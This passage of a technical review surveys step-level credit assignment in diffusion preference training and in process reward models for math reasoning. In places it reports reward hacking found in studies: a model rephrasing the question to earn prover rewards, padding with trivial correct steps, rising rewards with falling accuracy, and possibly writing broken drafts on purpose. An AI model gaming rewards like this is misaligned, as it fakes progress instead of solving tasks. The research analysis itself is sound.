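Other researchers kept the copied label but changed how much each step counts. *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts equal weights with an earlier scheme that favours early steps, and derives a method that favours the middle ones. It reports improvements of 3.3–6.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.0–3.1% for SDXL, its larger successor. But these weights can't turn a positive label into a negative one, so if a late step made a winning image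 worse, the model still learns to repeat the mistake, though more slowly if that step has a smaller weight.

### The cat with a fused leg

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a mistake, using two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". One image wins because it shows the animals in the right arrangement, even though the cat's leg has merged with the dog's body. The other has a worse layout but better details.

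Applying the verdict to the winner's early steps is reasonable, because they placed the animals correctly. But applying it to every step also makes the late steps that fused the leg more likely, and discourages the late steps that drew cleaner details in the losing image. In another of their examples, an image wins because it has the right number of doughnuts, even though the colour inside a doughnut's hole doesn't match the background.

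Over many pairs, some of these errors should cancel out, since an image with a fused leg presumably loses more comparisons than it wins. But people may consistently care more about layout than details, and then the labels will contain little information about details. Liang and colleagues also argue that the two images in a pair differ so much in layout that a model could hardly learn anything subtle about detail from comparing them, even if someone labelled every step correctly.

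It isn't clear how often the two standards conflict. Liang and colleagues say this is hard to measure without a set of images that people have labelled for beauty alone. The 2025 paper on latent reward models instead used automatic scores to compare images in Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between generated images. Nearly half of the winning images scored lower than the losing ones on aesthetics, about 40% scored lower on matching the prompt, and over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two.

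That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because if two unrelated scores favour the loser in 50% and 40% of pairs, the winner will be behind on at least one of them in 70% of pairs (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). The aesthetic score also agreed with people's choices only slightly more often than chance. Perhaps people often chose the less attractive image because it matched the prompt, or the score is a poor measure of what they find attractive.

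### Giving both candidates the same starting point

Liang and colleagues' remedy, step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), compares images that have the same layout because they come from the same half-finished image. At each step, the program makes four slightly cleaner candidates from one noisy image. A separate "step-aware preference model" scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The program picks one of the four at random and continues from it. When it always continued from the best candidate, or always from the worst, the aesthetic score was lower than the original model's.

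Because the candidates are only one step apart, they differ mainly in small details. In SDXL the differences were too small for a useful comparison, so the researchers ran each candidate for four steps before judging it.

The table shows their results for SDXL. PickScore and ImageReward are models that predict which images people will prefer.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) |
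|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original SDXL | 21.95 | 0.538 | 5.950 | 53.43 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 0.944 | 6.015 | 59.58 |
| SPO | 23.06 | 1.080 | 6.364 | 55.20 |

SPO made the images more attractive, while Diffusion-DPO did more to make them match the prompt. This would be expected if layout and detail are partly separate jobs, since SPO never compares two very different layouts. When ten people compared 300 pairs of images from the two methods, they preferred SPO's in 58.3% of cases for visual appeal but in only 52.8% overall. PickScore is not an independent test of SPO, because the researchers built SPO's step judge from it.

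SPO was meant to avoid applying the verdict on a finished image to every step that made it. It no longer does this when training the generator, but it still does when training the step judge. Liang and colleagues took pairs of finished images with people's choices, added the same noise to both, and kept the label. If the cat with the fused leg won as a finished image, every noisy version of it is also labeled as better.

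This is less damaging than copying labels directly to the generator. The judge is trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs and can learn that images with clean details tend to win. When it then compares two candidates with the same layout, they differ almost entirely in their details. SPO can therefore use a judge of general quality to assess detail by choosing which candidates it compares, without giving it a different standard for late steps.

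SPO also doesn't judge the steps that most determine the layout. Above *t* = 750, the images were too noisy for its judge, so it counts all candidates as tied. Including those steps when training Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered the aesthetic score from 5.887 to 5.111, below the original model's 5.365. Yet in the latent reward experiment, the same part of the process was the most useful to train. The two experiments used different judges, so their results depend on how well each judge handled noise as well as on what the steps do.

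### What one finished image can't show

In their 2025 paper, Ren and colleagues made two objections to D3PO. One was that a single finished image can't show how good an intermediate image was, since fresh noise at later steps could have led to many different results. In their method, TailorPO, they judge an intermediate image by its expected final quality instead.

Suppose a noisy image with a good layout will end up with a score of 5 or 9, depending on luck with the details, while one with a poor layout will end up with 2 or 6. If each outcome is equally likely, the good layout averages 7 and the poor one 4. But one time in four, the good layout will score 5 and the poor one 6, and copying those final scores back to the earlier steps will label the poor layout as better.

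If each step is judged by expected final quality, layout and detail don't need separate standards. Early on, the details are still open, so expected quality depends mostly on layout. Near the end, the layout is fixed, so a step can change expected quality only through the details. TailorPO judges every step by final quality and is meant to estimate each step's contribution more accurately.

Ren and colleagues remove all the predicted noise from an unfinished image at once and score the resulting guess, because finishing each image many times would take too much computation during training. This replaces the average score of many possible images with the score of one average image, and the two can differ. If a cat might face left or right, the average image is a blur of the two, which may score worse than either.

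To check the estimate, they finished each of 100 noisy images 100 times. The steps count down from 20. For the original model's aesthetic score, the average error was 5.5% at step 12 and 1.3% at step 4. For a score that measured how small a file the image could be compressed into, the average errors at those steps were 22.6% and 3.9%.

They argue that such errors matter little because training depends only on which candidate is better. But an error of 5.5% in an aesthetic score of about 5.8 is roughly 0.3 points, and two candidates from the same noisy image may differ by much less. The ranking is reliable only if the errors for both candidates are similar, which they didn't measure. They also trained on steps 20 and 16 but didn't report the errors at those steps.

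### How a comparison can point the wrong way

Their other objection concerns the direction in which D3PO changes the model. At each step, the model predicts an average next image, μ, and the program adds random noise to it. Training moves this prediction towards the image that actually came next in the winning trajectory, and away from the one that came next in the losing trajectory. If the two noisy images affect the model's settings in nearly the same way, the combined change points in the direction

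(xʷₜ₋₁ − xˡₜ₋₁) + (μˡ − μʷ)

The first bracket points from the losing image to the winning one, as it should, but the second can point the other way. For example, the model might predict a brightness of 0.8 for one pixel in the winning trajectory, which the noise lowers to 0.7, and 0.2 for the same pixel in the losing one, which the noise raises to 0.3. The first bracket is then 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and the second is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. Their sum is −0.2, so training makes the pixel darker even though it was brighter in the winning image.

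An individual comparison can easily mislead. Here, the winner's step darkened the pixel, which was bright because of earlier steps. But this doesn't prove that D3PO trains the model wrongly on average. At the start of training, while the model still matches its frozen copy, the changes from many fresh pairs raise the chance of winning on average, for the same reason that a uniform final reward is unbiased. That guarantee no longer holds once the two models differ.

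If both candidates start from the same noisy image, their predictions are identical and the second bracket is zero. TailorPO therefore makes two candidates from one image, just as SPO makes four from one image. TailorPO then continues from the better candidate, an approach that worked in this case although it had failed for Liang and colleagues.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 simple prompts about animals. The original model's images had an average aesthetic score of 5.79. Training with that score as the reward raised the average to 5.89 with SPO, 6.46 with D3PO and 6.66 with TailorPO. A version of TailorPO that also nudges the better candidate towards a higher score reached 6.96.

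Ren and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Ranking the intermediate images separately gave an aesthetic score of 6.40, no better than D3PO's copied verdicts, although the two results come from different runs. Giving both candidates the same starting point raised the score to 6.69, so in this experiment the improvement seems to have come from the shared starting point.

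Assigning credit to each step more accurately doesn't help if the final score rewards the wrong thing. When the score favored images that compress into small files, TailorPO did far better than D3PO. But both methods, and an older one tested alongside them, produced animals on blank backgrounds.

### Judging images through the noise

A step judge has to evaluate images that are mostly noise. SPO's judge uses a reconstruction of the finished image, which is very blurry in early steps. A diffusion model can already interpret noisy images, so the 2025 paper turned one into a judge, called a latent reward model. "Latent" refers to the compressed form in which these generators process images before decoding them into pixels.

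Its training data again consist of finished images with noise added and the original label kept. The researchers recognized that if an image won because of its details, heavy noise may hide those details, and the losing image may then be the better one to continue from.

They dealt with this by discarding pairs in which the winner was clearly worse in some respect. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs, in which the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser on two measures and was at most half a point behind on the aesthetic score. Training on the filtered pairs gave an aesthetic score of 5.945 and a GenEval score of 48.39%, compared with 5.772 and 45.66% without the filter. When they required the winner's aesthetic score to be at least as high as the loser's, the trained model's aesthetic score rose to 6.390, but its GenEval score fell to 45.77%.

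The filter removes many conflicts like the one between the cat's position and its leg, but it doesn't train the judge to give more weight to position in early steps and to the leg in late ones. That would require people to label layout and detail separately. The judge's judgments may still depend on different features at different steps, because it can't respond to details that noise has hidden.

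On SDXL, the new method scored 59.27% on GenEval, compared with 57.78% for Diffusion-DPO and 50.52% for SPO. Its aesthetic score was about the same as SPO's (6.360 and 6.343). Using a judge that could also assess the early steps seems to have recovered the improvement in layout that SPO missed.

### Paying each step for what it added

Many newer image generators are flow models, which learn in which direction and how fast to move from noise towards an image. They normally add no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise determines the result. SPO needs several different candidates from the same point, so it can't train a flow model without changes.

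Flow-GRPO, published in 2025, gets around this by adding random noise at each step during training. In its usual setup, the model makes 24 images for a prompt in ten steps each, and a reward model scores the finished images. Flow-GRPO then compares each image's score with the group's average and copies the result, a number rather than a win or loss, back to every step that made the image. Group relative policy optimization gives every token in a response the same credit in this way when it trains a language model.

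*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step credit for the change it made to the predicted final score. To predict that score, it lets the model finish from each intermediate image without adding more noise, then scores the result. If the predicted scores along a trajectory are 21, 22, 21.5 and 23, the three steps get credits of 1, −0.5 and 1.5. These add up to 2, the total improvement, as in reward shaping with the predicted final score as the potential. So *DenseGRPO* also judges every step by the same final standard.

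At one of the last steps, the predicted score fell in nearly every trajectory, apparently because Flow-GRPO was adding too much noise so late in the process. Flow-GRPO would still have rewarded that step whenever the finished image was better than average, because it copies the verdict on the image back to every step. Deng and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of noise separately for each step.

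They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Original | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching the prompt (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Rendering text correctly | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |

The first two tasks left little room for improvement over Flow-GRPO. On the third, the improvement was larger, but a separate measure of image quality was only 4.06, compared with 4.22 for Flow-GRPO and 4.07 for the original model. The researchers acknowledge "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score in ways that didn't make the images better.

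A poor estimate of each step's contribution can be worse than giving every step the final image's score. When Deng and colleagues predicted the finished image in a single jump, their method did worse than Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same score. This was probably because reward models are less accurate on the unclear images that a single jump produces. Letting the model finish all the remaining steps gave the best results, but increased the time for 20 rounds of training from 11 to 19 GPU hours.

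### Steps with delayed effects

In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also followed predicted scores along individual trajectories and found that the scores often went up and down. In two of their examples, a step lowered the predicted score but the finished image turned out well, so Flow-GRPO would have reinforced that step.

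Tong and colleagues also reward each step for the change it made to the predicted score, except at "turning points", where the score stops moving against the overall trend and starts moving with it. Suppose the score goes from 22 to 21.5, then to 21.6, 22.5 and 23. The second step added only 0.1, but it came just before a long rise, so they credit it with the whole improvement from 21.5 to 23, or 1.5.

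Extra credit for a turning point makes sense if that step prepared the later ones in a way that the prediction missed. But if the later steps went well by luck, the turning point still gets the credit, which is the problem the research was meant to solve. Exact predictions would already include any delayed benefit, making the extra credit unnecessary.

In their experiments, PickScore was 24.02 with Flow-GRPO and 24.67 or 24.73 with the new method, depending on how strictly they defined a turning point. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the new method needed about 700 training steps to reach a reward that took Flow-GRPO about 2,300. Each of its training steps takes longer, but it was also ahead after equal training time. They found that the last one or two denoising steps hardly affected the result.

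In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generate up to six candidates from the same noisy image at each step, and a judge built from a diffusion model scores them without finishing them. When this judge scored only finished images, training raised the image generator's score on HPSv3, another predictor of human preferences, from 8.95 to 10.07. Scoring every step raised it to 10.28, and training converged in less than a third of the GPU hours.

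This judge was also trained on finished images with noise added, 1.4 million pairs in all. It agreed with people's choices 74.0% of the time for clean images, 73.0% at *t* = 500 and 65.1% at *t* = 750, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable throughout the process, though they report no figure for the noisiest quarter. Their test measures how often the judge picks the finished image people chose when noise partly hides the images. To show that it can identify promising intermediate images, they would have to finish each of many such images several times, as Ren and colleagues did, and compare the average results with the judge's scores.

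## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning steps were good?

A judge can only predict what an unfinished image will become, because the image is not yet right or wrong. A step in a mathematical solution is easier to judge, because a reader can often check it without knowing how the solution ends. But a correct step may bring the solver no closer to the answer, and a mistaken step may still lead to the answer. Developers who reward reasoning steps have to decide whether they care about the step being correct or about it helping the solver reach the answer.

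### A problem with a useful dead end

Two positive numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20. What is the sum of their squares?

A student is told that a + b = 10 and ab = 20, and has to find a² + b². She first looks for whole numbers that fit, but 2 and 8 multiply to 16, 3 and 7 multiply to 21, and no pair gives 20. She gives up on this approach and squares the sum, but misremembers the formula as (a + b)² = a² + ab + b² and gets 100 − 20 = 80. She compares that with the pairs she tried earlier. The squares of 2 and 8 add up to 68 and those of 3 and 7 to 58, so the answer should be between 58 and 68. She corrects the formula to a² + 2ab + b² and gets 100 − 40 = 60, which is right.

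A step is valid if it is true and follows from what came before. It is useful if it makes a correct final answer more likely, and informative if it reveals something about the problem, even when the approach fails. The search for whole numbers was valid and informative, although the final calculation doesn't use it. The wrong formula was invalid but probably useful, because squaring the sum is the right method and left her one correction away from the answer. If she had written that both numbers must be smaller than 10, the step would have been valid but would hardly have helped.

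A step can be useful because of the information it provides, as the failed search was here when it exposed the mistake. The same search would only have taken up time for a student who remembered the formula. The student in this example may also have learned to check an answer by finding numbers it must lie between, which could help her with other problems but can't improve her result on this one.

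The answer alone doesn't show any of this. Marking every step correct because the answer was correct would approve the wrong formula. If she had stopped at 80, marking every step wrong would have rejected the search that could have led her to the right answer.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution many times

People can check and label each step, but this is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used substitute that needs only the correct final answer. It defines the quality of a step as the probability that a solution continuing from that step will reach the correct answer.

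They estimated this from repeated continuations by a language model, the completer. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

soft label = correct continuations / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

If six of eight continuations from the student's wrong formula reach 60, the formula gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and trained their process reward model on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions.

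The labels were useful for training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, rewarding the steps raised the accuracy of a small language model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewarding only the whole solution raised it to 31.3%. So a label can help a model find more correct answers even if it doesn't measure validity.

However, hard labels can easily mark a mistake as a good step. If the completer recovers from a particular mistake one time in ten, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the mistake will get a label of 1. If the completer recovers one time in four, the chance is 90%.

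Requiring more successes would catch more of these mistakes, but it would also reject valid steps in difficult problems, where the completer often fails for unrelated reasons. If two of eight continuations succeed, we can't tell from the count whether the completer recovered from a mistake twice or went wrong six times after a valid step.

### Finding mistakes and choosing answers

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained separate process reward models on labels from repeated continuations, from a language model acting as a judge, and from people. They compared the models on two tests.

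In the first test, ProcessBench, a model has to find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. In the second test, the model chooses one of eight solutions to each problem and is scored only on the final answer of the solution it chose.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Correct answers chosen (%) |
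|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding mistakes, despite the smaller number of samples, and worst for choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three models. The differences in finding mistakes are much larger. The fairest comparison is between continuations and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions.

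The judge's advantage came from the harder problems. On olympiad problems, the model trained on continuations classified only 41.3% of flawless solutions as flawless, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed on hard problems, so that valid steps got bad labels.

A model that is poor at finding mistakes can still choose answers well, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues report that, in ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a process reward model from the *Math-Shepherd* project found the mistake in only 13.9% on average, while their model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. A model that rejects such a solution has judged the steps correctly, but it loses a point on a test of choosing correct answers.

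They got better results by keeping a solution only if the labels from the continuations and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The meaning of the labels also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the chance that a step is valid, but not if each is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If a solution's chance of success is 50% after each of three steps, multiplying gives 12.5%, though the chance is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better in this second case. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use "process reward model" for models that produce either kind of score, so the name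 doesn't show which kind is meant.

A stronger completer does not necessarily bring the labels closer to human judgement, because it also recovers from more mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels and found agreement of 61.0% to 66.5%. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%.

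They then had a language model check each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly corrected the one being judged. If it found such a correction, they no longer counted the continuation as a success. For one completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 71.0%. In the student's problem, continuations that reached 60 by correcting the formula would no longer count as evidence that the formula was correct.

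Xie and colleagues argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on who continues from it. That is true of a step's validity, but its usefulness does depend on the solver, and their correction deliberately removes part of that dependence. Even so, when their reward model chose among eight solutions, the share of correct answers rose from 71.5% to 74.7% with the correction. A further round of training, in which the reward model's predictions replaced labels that differed strongly from them, brought this to 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer.

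### What follows the first mistake

Many process reward models learn nothing from the steps after the first mistake, because their developers discard those steps or assume they are all wrong. This is reasonable for short solutions, in which a wrong number usually makes everything after it wrong. But reasoning models write much longer solutions and sometimes go back to fix an error, as the student did.

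Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no mistakes, and the other had mistakes that the solver later corrected. The table shows how often each model accepted a solution as correct.

| Process reward model | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
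| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

These results show that the models often reject solutions that reach a correct answer, but they do not necessarily show that the models misjudge individual steps. A corrected mistake is still a wrong step, and a model built to detect wrong steps should give it a low score. That score should not count against the correction or anything after it.

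Yang and colleagues therefore wrote two rules for labelling later steps. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong, but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is right. Under these rules, the student's formula and the 80 she got from it are wrong, while her corrected formula and the 60 are right. OpenAI's o1 model applied the rules to the training solutions. People who checked a sample of labels accepted 96.3% of o1's, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

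The resulting reward model judged individual steps better than five others, with an F1 score of 0.828 against 0.768 for the next best. This test somewhat favoured it, since o1 also helped to label the test solutions. Using the model to choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems gave 81.6% correct answers, compared with 77.8% for the next best model.

The labels after the first mistake explain only a little of this. In a separate comparison, leaving them out lowered accuracy on the MATH problems from 79.2% to 78.0%, and adding more solutions to replace the missing labels brought it back to 79.2%. On a harder competition, the full labels still gave better results, but the difference was only one or two problems out of 30. The main benefit of labelling later steps may be that each solution provides more training data.

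How much this matters in practice also depends on how often models correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models rarely change an answer when they re-examine their solution. *FoE* (2026) examined how models handle their errors. In first attempts at a problem, 67.1% of cases were true corrections, in which the model found and fixed the error, and 32.4% were "fake" corrections. In later attempts at the same problem, true corrections were no longer the most common outcome. A labeller therefore can't assume that a step beginning "wait, let me check" has fixed anything.

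Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model on final answers alone, without step labels or continuations. They assume that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link, so they treat every step as right if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the reward model has to identify which.

They first tried scoring each solution by its worst point alone. The reward model then learned to score only the finished solution, which is enough to predict the result, and gave meaningless scores to everything before it. A weighted average worked better. It gives some weight to every step and the most weight to the points where an error seems most likely.

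Their main analysis leaves out self-correction, though they say the method can be adapted to it. Without that adaptation, applying the principle to a correct answer is the same as copying the final verdict back to every step. The student's wrong formula would therefore count as correct because she ended at 60.

### Mistakes that look right

Process reward models also give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large public set of solutions with human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A reward model that scores uncertain steps as correct will therefore usually be right.

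On the PRMBench test, one Qwen process reward model identified 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the wrong ones, so it accepted more than two-thirds of the mistakes. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, identified 82.9% of the correct steps and 58.2% of the wrong ones. Not every model was biased toward accepting steps. GenPRM-7B identified 52.3% of the correct steps and 73.9% of the wrong ones.

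Accepting a wrong solution does more lasting harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose a program generates many solutions to a problem, a judge accepts or rejects each, and the program picks one of those accepted. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are right, and α the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every right solution, then as the number of solutions grows, the chance of picking a right one approaches

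p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 20 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 20 plus 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 24 wrong solutions. The program then picks a right one only about 45% of the time, and generating more solutions doesn't help. If the judge instead rejected all the wrong solutions and half of the right ones, the program would have to generate more solutions before the judge accepted one, but that one would be right.

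This calculation concerns whole solutions, so PRMBench's figures for single steps can't be used in it directly. It also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. But it explains why a reward model can seem accurate on average and still be a poor guide to which solution to choose.

To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues train a reward model to compare a right and a wrong next step from the same point, much as some image methods compare two candidates from one half-denoised image. This lowered the share of mistakes the model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. To get enough wrong steps, they also take later steps from the same solution and treat them as wrong when they come too early. These steps can still be true, so the training may also penalize a solver for taking a legitimate shortcut.

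Labels for individual steps still seem hard to replace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low at finding mistakes, and that the best model in its comparison was trained on additional large-scale step labels.

### Why valid steps are not enough

Even a perfect judge of validity could be a bad source of rewards, because a model can produce any number of valid steps without solving the problem. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *CAPO*, where they used a language model to identify wrong steps and penalized the model being trained for them. When the penalty was too large, the model learned to write long series of simple, correct steps. Its answers scored better per token, but fewer of its final answers were correct.

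They corrected this by giving the final answer twice the weight of the step penalty. In a solution that ends correctly, valid steps receive 2 and wrong ones receive 1, so the student's wrong formula would still get some credit for leading to 60, but less than her valid steps. They also found that the step penalty mattered most late in training, when it helped distinguish between solutions that reached the same answer by better or worse reasoning.

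In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success, not for whether it is valid. They reject validity as the standard because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer. They call the change in the chance of success progress, and it corresponds to the step's advantage in reinforcement learning.

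Ranking steps by progress gives a different order from ranking them by the chance of success. Suppose a step in one attempt lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, while a step in another raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that keeps the attempt with the higher chance will keep the first, even though its latest step made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues score each step by combining progress with the chance of success, so that the search also explores attempts that are improving.

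Progress can be measured with a separate solver, called a prover. If the model in training were its own prover, the progress reward would add nothing on average, because learning from the final result already credits each step with the progress that this model can make from it. The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong, because a very weak one fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad.

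One way to get a stronger prover is to let a model attempt a problem *K* times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *Q*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table shows the effect of a good step that raises *Q* from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
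|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The same step shows much more progress with four attempts than with one, but with 32 attempts that progress almost disappears. In experiments with a small model, a prover likewise worked better with four attempts than with two or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the model it helps to train. A 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and a 9-billion-parameter model.

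One model was rewarded for each step according to how likely a strong prover was to succeed after it. The model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so the useless step got a high score. It would have scored zero if the reward had measured progress.

On MATH problems, searching with these rewards was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding them to the outcome reward improved accuracy by over 6% and needed a sixth to a fifth as many training samples. The trained model also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

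Progress rewards resemble reward shaping, but their effect doesn't cancel out, because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only for its own progress. A good step can therefore earn a reward in a solution that fails, but the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. If a step were also credited for all the progress made after it, the total would be the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance doesn't depend on the step, so on average the model would learn the same thing as from the final result.

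Progress measures usefulness, so the student's wrong formula could earn credit if recovering from it is easier for the prover than starting from scratch. Her dead-end search for whole numbers could also earn credit, but only if the prover uses what the earlier pairs revealed.

### The case for checking only the answer

Although these methods were available, DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, was trained without process rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company where several of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked, released it in January 2025. Its precursor, R1-Zero, was trained using rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format.

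DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models early in the project and gave them up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that rewards from a trained model inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model would complicate the whole process.

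In a test by Yang and colleagues, people accepted 96.3% of a model's labels, which suggests that judging the steps has become less of an obstacle in mathematics. It is still hard in subjects where experts would disagree about what counts as a mistake. Defining a step also remains awkward, because many researchers split a solution at its line breaks, which may cut an argument in half or combine two arguments in one step.

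Reward hacking is probably the strongest objection to process rewards. A rule that compares an answer with the correct one gives a model little to exploit, whereas a reward model has errors that training can amplify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when training used a reward model for helpfulness, its scores didn't always match what people wanted, and performance on complex reasoning could get worse. This is only indirect evidence against process rewards, because that reward model scored helpfulness rather than reasoning steps.

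*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. When the researchers trained language models with several existing process reward models, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. They also built a process reward model that held up better. At each step, it estimates the probability *h* that the solution has just become impossible to rescue. The chance that the whole solution succeeds is the product of (1 − *h*) over all its steps. For example, if *h* is 0.1 at each of three steps, the chance of success is 0.9³, or about 73%.

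By this definition, the student's formula was not a fatal error, because she recovered from it. Training with this reward model worked about as well as training with checked answers, which suggests that "inevitably" was too strong. However, the chance of success can only fall as the solution continues, so if the reward model misclassifies a recoverable error as fatal, a later correction can't raise the score.

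In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) also report trying many kinds of process reward and finding "none to be effective". They used two artificial tasks. In one, a model had to work out a dish's price from a chain of comparisons with other dishes, or answer "Unknown" if a necessary comparison was missing. In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. Half of the questions had no answer.

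The researchers tried splitting the reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. To score the steps, they used a language model, compared intermediate values with the correct ones, and measured how uncertain the model was. They also tried different ways of combining these scores with the reward for the answer. They concluded that even plausible rewards each suited only one task, since a good step in algebra looks different from a good step in logic.

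This is weaker support for outcome rewards than it first appears, because the models were small (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) and outcome rewards also failed in the price task. All three models ended up answering "Unknown" to every question in that task, which gave them exactly 50% accuracy. If every attempt at a difficult question is wrong, all the attempts get the same reward, so group relative policy optimization has no differences in reward to learn from.

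Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised accuracy on the price task to 99.3% for one model and to 65.7% and 60.6% for the other two. Training first on easier questions raised two of the models to 94.1% and 97.1%, but the smallest one still answered "Unknown" every time.

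## How can a plan, a draft and a revision each get their own reward?

The boundary between one step of reasoning and the next is often unclear. A draft and its revision are easier to tell apart, especially if the draft is a computer program, because a developer can run it and score the result before the revision starts. After scoring the revision too, the developer must decide how to use the two scores to credit each stage.

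Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) studied this problem in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, using a language model that redraws pictures. The model sees a target image, such as a diagram, and writes a program to reproduce it in TikZ, a language for figures in scientific documents. After the program runs, the model compares the resulting picture with the target and writes a revised program. If the first program doesn't run, the model gets a short error message and tries to repair it. Each drawing gets a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the target, and a program that doesn't run gets 0.

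### Two scores and two credits

Let S₀ be the score of the first drawing and S₁ the score of the revised one. Tian and colleagues credit the draft with S₁ and the revision with S₁ − S₀.

To see why, suppose the model collects points as it works, starting from zero. The draft brings in S₀ points. The revision brings in S₁ − S₀, which is negative if it makes the drawing worse. The total is

S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) = S₁

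so the points always add up to the final score. An action can affect the points that come after it but not those that came before, so its credit should include everything from that action onwards. For the draft, this is S₀ + (S₁ − S₀), or S₁. For the revision, it is S₁ − S₀. The same result follows from potential-based shaping with the first drawing's score as the potential.

The two credits don't add up to S₁, because the improvement made in revision counts towards both. That is reasonable, since the improvement depended on the draft as well as the revision.

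Crediting the draft with S₁ − S₀, like the revision, could reward a worse draft over a better one. If one draft scores 0.1 and ends at 0.5, while another scores 0.6 and ends at 0.8, the first gets a credit of 0.4 and the second only 0.2, although the second led to the better drawing. The model could learn to write broken programs on purpose, because a draft that scores 0 leaves the most room for improvement.

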